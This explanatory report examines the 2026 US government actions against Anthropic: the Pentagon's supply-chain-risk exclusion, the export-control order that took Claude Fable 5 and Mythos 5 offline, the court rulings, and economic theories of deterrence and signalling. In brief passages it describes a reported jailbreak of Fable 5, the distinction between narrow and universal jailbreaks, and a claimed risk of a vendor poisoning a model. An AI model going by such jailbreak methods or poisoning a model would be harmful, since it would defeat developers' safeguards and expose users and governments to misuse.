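# When a government singles out one frontier AI developer: effects on companies, customers, staff and public trust

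## What it means to single out one AI developer

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments buy and regulate these models, and occasionally a government restricts one company's models while its competitors keep selling theirs. The two fullest examples are actions the US government took in 2026 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models.

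On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), announced that he would exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain as a national-security risk. The company had refused a contract clause that would have let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use", and insisted on keeping two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back 19 days later.

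### Selective action and its neighbours

Selective action means an adverse government measure that names one developer or its models while close substitutes stay available. The availability of substitutes matters most because, if the danger lies in the technology and not in the company, the substitutes should pose it too, and the government should explain why it left them alone. It may well have a good explanation. For example, a regulator can reasonably recall one carmaker's cars for faulty brakes without recalling its competitors' cars. Calling a measure selective therefore doesn't settle whether it was lawful or wise.

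A general rule applies to every developer that meets its terms. Hegseth issued one on 9 January 2026, when he told officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he later told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. So a generally worded rule led to a conflict with one company. The Pentagon is still applying that rule if it declines to sign with a company that rejects the term, but it singles the company out if it also declares it a threat to national security.

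A customer's decision to buy elsewhere is not selective action either. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move its systems off Claude. But Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases by barring everyone who does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers later described a much narrower restriction to the court, under which contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Even the narrower version restricts contracts between private companies, which an ordinary decision not to buy does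 not do. The appeals judges who sided with the Pentagon saw the dispute as essentially contractual, but they too called the exclusion "a materially adverse action", in the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Restrictions that a developer accepts on request are harder to classify. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, said it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers. It did so at the administration's request, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). No order bound OpenAI, so the case falls just outside the definition. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI would have known that when it agreed.

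An inquiry into several firms at once does not single out one developer either. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an investigation can be costly but does not by itself favour one competitor over another.

### Comparable in what respect?

A comparable model is a rival's model that matches the restricted one on the property the government gives as its reason for the restriction. That property differs from case to case. Two people can agree on every fact about a measure and still disagree about whether it was selective, because they are comparing models on different properties.

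Often the property is capability. By Anthropic's account, the June order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. If so, the order was selective in this sense. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it also complained that the government's letter gave no specifics, so it is hard to know whether the company was answering the government's real concern.

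Officials may care instead about safeguards, meaning how easily someone can talk the model into doing what its developer forbids. Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that every developer's safeguards give way to narrow ones. By that measure, nearly every frontier model is comparable to Fable 5 or worse. The weakness in this argument is that a gap in the safeguards of a very strong model could expose more than the same gap in a weaker one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Officials could reasonably consider capability and safeguards together and conclude that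 few models were comparable to Fable 5.

Whether other AI developers are comparable to Anthropic also depends on their contract terms, which are central to the Pentagon case. The government conceded in California that Claude, as a technology, is no riskier than any other "black box" model. But a rival that has signed the "any lawful use" term differs from Anthropic on the point the Pentagon cared about. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave Anthropic's refusal of that term as the reason for the exclusion. Thayer (2026) made the policy case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether a critical tool will work when they need it. On that reasoning, the other vendors were never comparable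 to Anthropic, so the Pentagon was treating unlike companies differently.

The remaining sense is ownership risk, the chance that whoever controls the developer will misuse its position. When Australia barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in 2025, officials worried that a foreign government could access the data. Whether Australia acted selectively therefore depends on how it treated other Chinese-owned chatbots. Leaving ChatGPT available would not show selective treatment, even though ChatGPT could do the same tasks.

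A case is harder to interpret when the government gives several reasons at once. The Pentagon memorandum that justified Anthropic's exclusion combined three reasons: AI models are open to manipulation, Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, and it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The first applies to every developer, the second separates Anthropic from companies that signed, and the third concerns speech rather than any model. Judge Lin gave most weight to the third and ruled for Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit majority gave most weight to the term Anthropic refused and ruled for the Pentagon.

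### The powers governments have used

*Exclusion from procurement.* Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), an agency head may bar a supplier and prohibit contractors from using it in work for the agency. The agency head must first find in writing that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An older statute, Section 3252, gives the Pentagon a similar power over its national-security systems, but it refers to sabotage by "an adversary", while FASCSA refers to "any person". Hegseth invoked both statutes to make his supply-chain-risk designation, the formal finding behind the exclusion. Two courts heard the dispute because challenges under FASCSA must go to the D.C. Circuit.

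Under export controls, the Commerce Department can forbid a company to pass certain goods or technology to foreign persons without a licence. The ban can apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's lawyers called the June directive the first known use of this power against a particular frontier model.

A European data-protection authority can order a company to stop processing residents' personal data. A chatbot may then have to leave the country temporarily, as ChatGPT did in Italy in 2023. Content regulators can order a service to remove or prevent certain kinds of output, and in some countries they can have internet providers block the service.

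*Consumer-protection subpoenas.* The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena doesn't stop a company from selling its products, but the company immediately faces legal costs, required disclosure and possible further action.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth also warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions, but he did not do so. Judge Lin thought the threat was inconsistent with the exclusion, because invoking the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, and three days later Hegseth announced that it was a danger.

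### The events of 2026

The dates below up to early March come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most later litigation dates come from the docket summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and those for June and July come from Anthropic and the Associated Press.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term in all Pentagon AI contracts |
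| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the term |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the exclusion |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal supply-chain-risk designation |
| 5 March | The Pentagon tells its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
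| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| Late March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks most of the measures |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the FASCSA exclusion |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its export-control directive; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request |
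| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, Mythos 5 only for approved US organisations |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules the February and March measures unlawful |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission confirms its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
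| 26 October | Anthropic files to list its shares on the stock market |
| 20 November | The rehearing request is still undecided |

Judge Lin's August decision remained in effect after the September ruling, according to ABC News in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). One court had therefore struck down the designation under Section 3252, while another had upheld the parallel designation under FASCSA. The request for a rehearing was pending when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

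### Why the effects are hard to measure

What happened to Anthropic after February can't simply be attributed to the exclusion, because other events could also have moved sales or public opinion, in either direction. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and the United States went to war with Iran almost immediately afterwards. Mythos followed in April. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when the June directive arrived, and by October investors were weighing a share offering.

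Even without the war and the launches, the order of events in February would make it hard to isolate the effect of the government's action. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on a Thursday, and the government acted against Anthropic the next day. A customer who signed up the following week might have admired the refusal, resented the punishment, or simply seen Claude in the news for the first time. Monthly figures cannot separate these motives. Newspapers had also covered the dispute in January, so some customers and contractors may have responded to the threat before the government acted. That Friday, the government took several measures at once, affecting civilian agencies, military contractors and Anthropic's own contracts.

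Researchers often handle this sort of problem with a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The obvious comparison group here is Anthropic's competitors, but they are affected too. Suppose 10,000 customers leave Anthropic and all of them go to OpenAI. Anthropic's count falls by 10,000 and OpenAI's rises by 10,000, so the estimated loss is 20,000, twice the true figure. If competitors also grow more cautious after seeing what happened to Anthropic, that adds a second error that is much harder to correct.

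The June shutdown offers better conditions for measuring effects. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), so few users can have prepared. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, which allows a comparison within one company. But Fable 5 was only days old and had no settled pattern of use to measure a change against. The effects of its return are no easier to isolate, because OpenAI had just restricted its own newest model.

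The sample is also very small, with two measures by one administration against one company in one year, and Anthropic is not typical of the industry. It describes safety as the core of its mission and had argued publicly for limits on military AI long before the dispute. A developer without that reputation might have lost more customers after a similar exclusion, or given in to the government before being excluded. Earlier cases from other countries and industries widen the sample, but they require comparing Claude with products that people use for quite different things.

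## Theory: why action against one firm can change the behaviour of others

Because there are so few cases to compare, this section uses theory to predict whom a selective action should affect, and how. Economists and psychologists have studied related problems for decades, mostly in tax audits, pollution fines and criminal courts. Their theories address how other companies decide whether to resist the next demand, and how the public decides whom to believe.

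### Deterrence by example

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment they expect, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The same arithmetic works for a developer that faces a government demand, even if refusing breaks no law. Let A be what it would cost the company to accept, including any customers and staff who would leave in protest. Let p be the chance that the government punishes a refusal, and L the loss if it does. A company that cares only about money accepts when

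A < p × L

Suppose, for illustration, that accepting a government demand would cost a company $50 million (A) and the penalty for refusing is $1 billion (L). If the company estimates the probability of punishment (p) at 1%, it expects a penalty of $10 million and refuses. Then the government punishes a rival for refusing the same demand, and the company raises its estimate of p to 10%. The expected penalty is now $100 million, so the company accepts, even though the demand and the size of the penalty haven't changed. It accepts once p exceeds 5%, which is A divided by L.

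One case can raise p, a company's estimate of its own risk of punishment, tenfold if the company was unsure what sort of government it was dealing with. Suppose it saw a 10% chance that this administration punishes refusals at all, and thought that such an administration would punish one refuser in ten. Then p is 1%. Once a rival is punished, the company knows that the administration punishes refusals, and p rises to 10%. A company that already knew this would have put p at 10% from the start, and the case would not have changed its estimate. So the first example should deter more than later ones.

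Rivals also learn about L. If the punished company recovers quickly, or a court blocks most of the measures, rivals may cut their estimate of L to $400 million. The expected penalty is then $40 million even with p at 10%, and refusing is again the cheaper choice.

Managers seem to weigh both the size of a fine and its likelihood. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act and found them equally sensitive to the two. The effect of a penalty's size is less certain for individuals. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), a study of speeding enforcement, describes the evidence on harsher sanctions as mixed.

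The best evidence that one firm's trouble can change another's behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, began issuing press releases about facilities that broke its rules. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. Other facilities improved so much that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match one press release. But employers seem to have feared a damaging reaction from their workers, so L should include what staff, customers and investors might do as well as what the government does.

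Other studies give less support to the idea that punishing one firm changes how others behave. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed 233 American firms about severe penalties imposed on others in their industry. Most firms were already complying for other reasons, and the paper concluded that news of the penalties mainly reassured them that compliance wasn't foolish and reminded them to check their routines. An AI developer that had accepted the "any lawful use" term before February 2026 would have been in much the same position. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), which drew on interviews with managers in electroplating and chemicals, found that sustained inspection mattered far more than single examples, and that deterrence worried large firms much less than small ones. Frontier developers may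 therefore be harder to frighten than the arithmetic suggests, although losing a whole government as a customer is also a far larger penalty than an ordinary pollution fine.

The calculation so far leaves out anything a company might gain by refusing, such as new customers, easier recruitment or a better reputation. Call this gain R. The company now accepts only if A + R < p × L. With p at 10%, it switches back to refusing once R exceeds $50 million. This assumes that the company gains R whether or not the government punishes it. If the goodwill comes only with the punishment, because few people would otherwise have heard of the dispute, the company has a 10% chance of gaining R, which must then exceed $500 million. Anthropic's case probably falls between the two, since Amodei refused in public a day before the government acted.

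Companies put some value on R. Most of the reputation-sensitive chemical firms that Gunningham and colleagues studied went well beyond what the law required. But the second firm to refuse may gain less than the first, if only because its refusal is less newsworthy.

### Costly signals

Any company can announce a principle, so an announcement alone gives the public little reason to believe it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an action is more convincing. In its example, employers can't tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1, but they can see how much education each applicant has. A unit of education costs less productive applicants 1 and productive ones half that, because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. Productive applicants will get the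 1.5 units, spending 0.75 to gain 1, but less productive applicants won't, because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even if it taught nobody anything useful.

If education were equally burdensome for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, even when a developer stands to lose a lot by refusing, its refusal is informative only if refusing is more worthwhile for a company that believes in its principle than for one that doesn't.

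Suppose the expected penalty for refusing is still $100 million. Accepting would cost a committed company $150 million, because its founders care about the principle and key staff would resign, but it would cost an opportunistic company only $20 million. If public admiration for refusing is worth $40 million to either company, the committed company refuses and the opportunist accepts, so people who see a refusal can infer commitment. If admiration is worth $90 million, the opportunist's cost of accepting, including the admiration it would forgo, rises to $110 million. It then refuses too, and the public can no longer tell the two companies apart.

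A refusal that turns out to be profitable may still have been sincere if the company expected to lose by it, but outsiders rarely know what a company expected. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats Anthropic's lost government business as a significant cost, but leaves open whether the company was acting on principle, positioning itself commercially or trying to reach a compromise. If Anthropic's leaders believed Hegseth was bluffing, they thought they were risking much less than they lost, and their refusal is weaker evidence of commitment. Any company that refuses later will have seen how Anthropic fared, so it deserves less credit if Anthropic did well.

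The kind of cost matters too. A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished between costs that the sender of a signal incurs at the outset, costs it incurs in instalments, and "reducible" costs that it can later recover. The brief also described "tying hands", or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Amodei's statement tied Anthropic's hands in this sense. The lost contracts looked like a cost in instalments, but that cost was reducible if new customers make up the revenue.

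Even a sincere signal has limited meaning. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it implies, and how the signal's meaning shifts with context. A company might publicly refuse one military use while quietly allowing a similar one. Spence noted that a characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a company's refusal to let its model control weapons is little evidence of how carefully it tests its products.

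The June shutdown signalled little about Anthropic's principles, because the Commerce Department forced the loss on the company. People may still have sympathised with Anthropic.

### Procedural justice

The public also judges the government. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people, even those who lose, accept an authority's decisions largely because of how it reached them. They consider whether the authority heard both sides, explained its reasons, applied the same rules to everyone, treated people with respect and meant well. In John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's early experiments on trials, participants accepted verdicts more readily after a fair procedure, whatever the verdict.

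A selective action is especially hard to reconcile with the principle that like cases should be treated alike, because anyone can see that the substitutes are still on sale. Officials can help by explaining what makes the restricted product different. Sometimes they have a good reason not to do so publicly, since publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers use it. But they can still give the company those details in private, and should hear its response.

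A fair hearing may not be enough to keep public trust. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* found that procedural justice had the strongest effect on the standing of courts, but mainly through people's sense that judges were trustworthy and concerned about them, and less through the fairness of the decision-making itself. By analogy, trust in a government might depend more on whether people believe it is sincerely protecting them or suspect it of settling a score than on how good its procedure is.

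Much of this research also concerns courts, which many people have dealt with in person, whereas hardly anyone has been through a supply-chain exclusion. In American surveys, political leanings predict opinions of the courts mainly among people with no direct experience of them. Nearly everyone who read about Anthropic's dispute lacked direct experience of such exclusions, so party loyalty could easily outweigh procedure in their opinions of it.

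### When it makes sense to start with one firm

Treating companies differently can be sensible when an enforcer can't deal with all of them at once. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a $1,000 penalty if an auditor catches them. The tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of returns. If it spreads the audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit 12% of people whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half rises to $120 and they stop, while the other half keep cheating. Uneven enforcement halves the cheating without any more audits, even though the two groups were equally dishonest.

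The advantage of focusing enforcement depends on three conditions, which fit the Anthropic cases unevenly. The targets must know about the focus in advance, as Anthropic did after Hegseth's ultimatum. They must also be unable to escape it. Patrolling one highway achieves little if drivers can take another, and in June, foreign users whom the government wanted to keep away from Fable 5 could have turned to a comparable model, if there was one. Finally, the enforcer's resources must be hard to expand. Expert testing of AI models may well be scarce, but once officials know that a second model has the same flaw, sending a second letter takes very little work.

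Lando and Shavell also don't claim that the unaudited half will behave better. That would require something like the "cascaded retreat" that Lemos and Stein describe in *Strategic Enforcement* (2010). Suppose ordinary violators face a $5,000 fine and the worst face $10,000, with a 50% chance of being caught in either case. Becoming one of the worst adds only $2,500 to the expected fine. If the police ignore ordinary violators and catch 90% of the worst, becoming one of the worst adds $9,000. Violators then cut back to avoid being among the worst, which lowers the level of violation that counts as among the worst, so they cut back again.

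This is the strongest economic case for acting first against the most capable or riskiest product. It can also apply to suppliers. The Pentagon worried about a vendor's usage limits, and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds the risk that the vendor will change its model in an update or withdraw it. Anthropic's models already had a substantial role in American defence and intelligence work, so a worried official could reasonably start with Anthropic.

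But companies retreat from whatever they think the government punished. Rivals will strengthen their safeguards if they believe weak ones caused the June order, but they will keep quiet if they believe the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for criticising it in the press. That silence would be a chilling effect, in which people or firms give up lawful speech or conduct for fear of punishment. The Pentagon's memorandum listed both technical risk and hostility in the press, so rivals could have drawn either lesson. Companies also stop retreating if they can coordinate, and a handful of developers who read each other's usage policies can settle on a common position far more easily than motorists can.

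Lemos and Stein are much more critical of punishing a few violators harshly without regard to who is worst. Enforcers then tend to pursue easy cases, while sophisticated offenders escape. In AI, the easy case might be the company with the most government business to lose, or the one that publishes the most about its own models' faults. Unlike a tax audit, restricting one company in a market with so few sellers also hands business to its competitors, who may then have reason to encourage the government.

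If an enforcer really is working through a list of products, it should eventually reach the next one. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the June order, which fits this explanation and deterrence equally well. The Pentagon dispute may also have been leading to a general rule. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), new federal procurement rules in development would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Such a rule would end the selective treatment, but the objection to the term itself would remain.

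### What the theories predict

These theories lead to five predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Rivals that have not yet accepted a demand should give way sooner after the government punishes a company for refusing it, and smaller rivals should move most. If they had accepted beforehand, or go on refusing in public, the example didn't change their choice. The draft procurement rules complicate this test, because a company might accept the term simply in anticipation of them.

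2. Customers with government business should leave the punished company at a higher rate than customers without any, since they risk their own contracts by staying. Similar departures in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a better product from a competitor.

3. If employees value the principle, the company that refused should find it easier to keep and recruit staff, and companies that accepted should see more protests and resignations. No change at either would mean that staff add little to the cost of accepting.

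4. Trust in the company should rise most among people who know what the refusal cost it, and should fade if they learn that refusing paid. It should also rise more after February, when Anthropic made a choice, than after June. An equal rise among people who know nothing of the cost would point to publicity or partisanship.

5. Trust in the government should fall less among people who think that officials gave reasons, heard the company and treated comparable models alike, including among people who dislike the result. If opinions simply follow party, and learning about the procedure doesn't shift them, procedural justice explains little about these disputes.

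## Court records: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The lesson other companies drew from Anthropic's exclusion depends on why they thought the Pentagon excluded it. The lawsuits are the best source on the Pentagon's reasons, because the government had to disclose the emails and memoranda behind its decision. Two courts examined the same central memorandum and disagreed about why Hegseth had acted.

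### The contract dispute

By 2025 Claude was well established in the Pentagon. According to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Officials gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance applied throughout.

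The D.C. Circuit said autonomous warfare could involve Claude picking out a military target, deciding that it met the criteria for attack, and launching a weapon. Anthropic prohibited this only by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing either of its usage limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on decisions about killing and on surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over these by email and exchanged draft clauses. Amodei's objections were partly technical, since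 he didn't think Claude was reliable enough to make decisions about killing. On surveillance, he argued that existing law doesn't address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

Michael was concerned about control. He said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. In his memorandum, he described this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, having to call a supplier during an operation would be a real problem for a commander, however the supplier described the arrangement.

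The argument became public in January. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" instruction under a heading that mocked "Utopian Idealism", Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but insisted that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic's head of policy said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth did not mention Claude being unsafe or insecure at the meeting. Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

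Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, and that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

### The orders and the paperwork

President Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

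The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated Monday 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. In his account, a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat to national security.

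Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the appeals court that it didn't receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". But the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September.

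### What the two statutes require

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that foreign intelligence services and other attackers could slip malicious code into the Pentagon's systems through its suppliers. FASCSA extends similar powers to the heads of other agencies. Both laws require written findings that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but they differ on most of the other points that mattered in court.

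| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a national-security system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating an information-technology product |
| Who decides | The defence secretary, after consulting procurement officials | The head of the agency |
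| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national-security need justifies acting first |
| Reach | Supplies for the Pentagon's national-security systems | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for its work |
| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

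Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Neither statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their government work, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that his ban had no statutory basis.

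### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out the measures while the case continued. In the order, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the measures were so broad that they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and barred a company from being a defence contractor if its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

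Her final ruling, on 27 August, was a summary judgment, which a judge may give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The main claim was retaliation, which in constitutional law means the government punishing a person or company for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

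Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech. She reasoned that Anthropic was publicly discussing how far the government should go in using frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract prompts the discussion. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech.

She judged motive mainly from what officials had written at the time. Trump and Hegseth had both attacked Anthropic's ideology in the posts announcing its punishment. Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company chose to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and he had listed its conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The timing also counted against the government, because nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, although the company had held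 the same two limits for two years. She saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, except to make an example of Anthropic.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when his company rejected the clause. They added that officials would have stopped negotiating if Anthropic's speech had angered them. Judge Lin thought the continuing talks showed the opposite, because the Pentagon was willing to make a deal with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public.

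She also used a government filing as evidence against the government. Its lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. From this she concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the clause on 27 February. This inference is weaker than her others because the lawyers' later description of a risk is little evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. He had also told Anthropic at their meeting that the designation would follow if it did not accept.

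In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports cited in the ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a suspected saboteur. Officials may have thought the right contract would remove the risk, but in that case their real concern was the contract, and Michael's memorandum exaggerated the threat of sabotage.

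Judge Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes away certain rights. Officials had taken away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work and publicly labelled it a danger without first showing it their evidence. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that required advance notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

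She thought advance notice could have changed the outcome, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon tests and approves each replacement. On 17 March Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would change Claude or cut it off around the time of an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from future updates. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a new model before delivering it, which any AI vendor could do.

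Judge Lin held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier who openly refuses a contract clause is neither hiding anything nor committing sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped the statute's safeguards. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would do, but he did not explain in the determination or in his letters to Congress which measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers could not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already dealt with risky subcontractors.

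The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Judge Lin also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. Even Thayer, who opposed the ruling and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

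### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. In a passage MeriTalk quoted, the three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They had yet to decide whether the exclusion was lawful.

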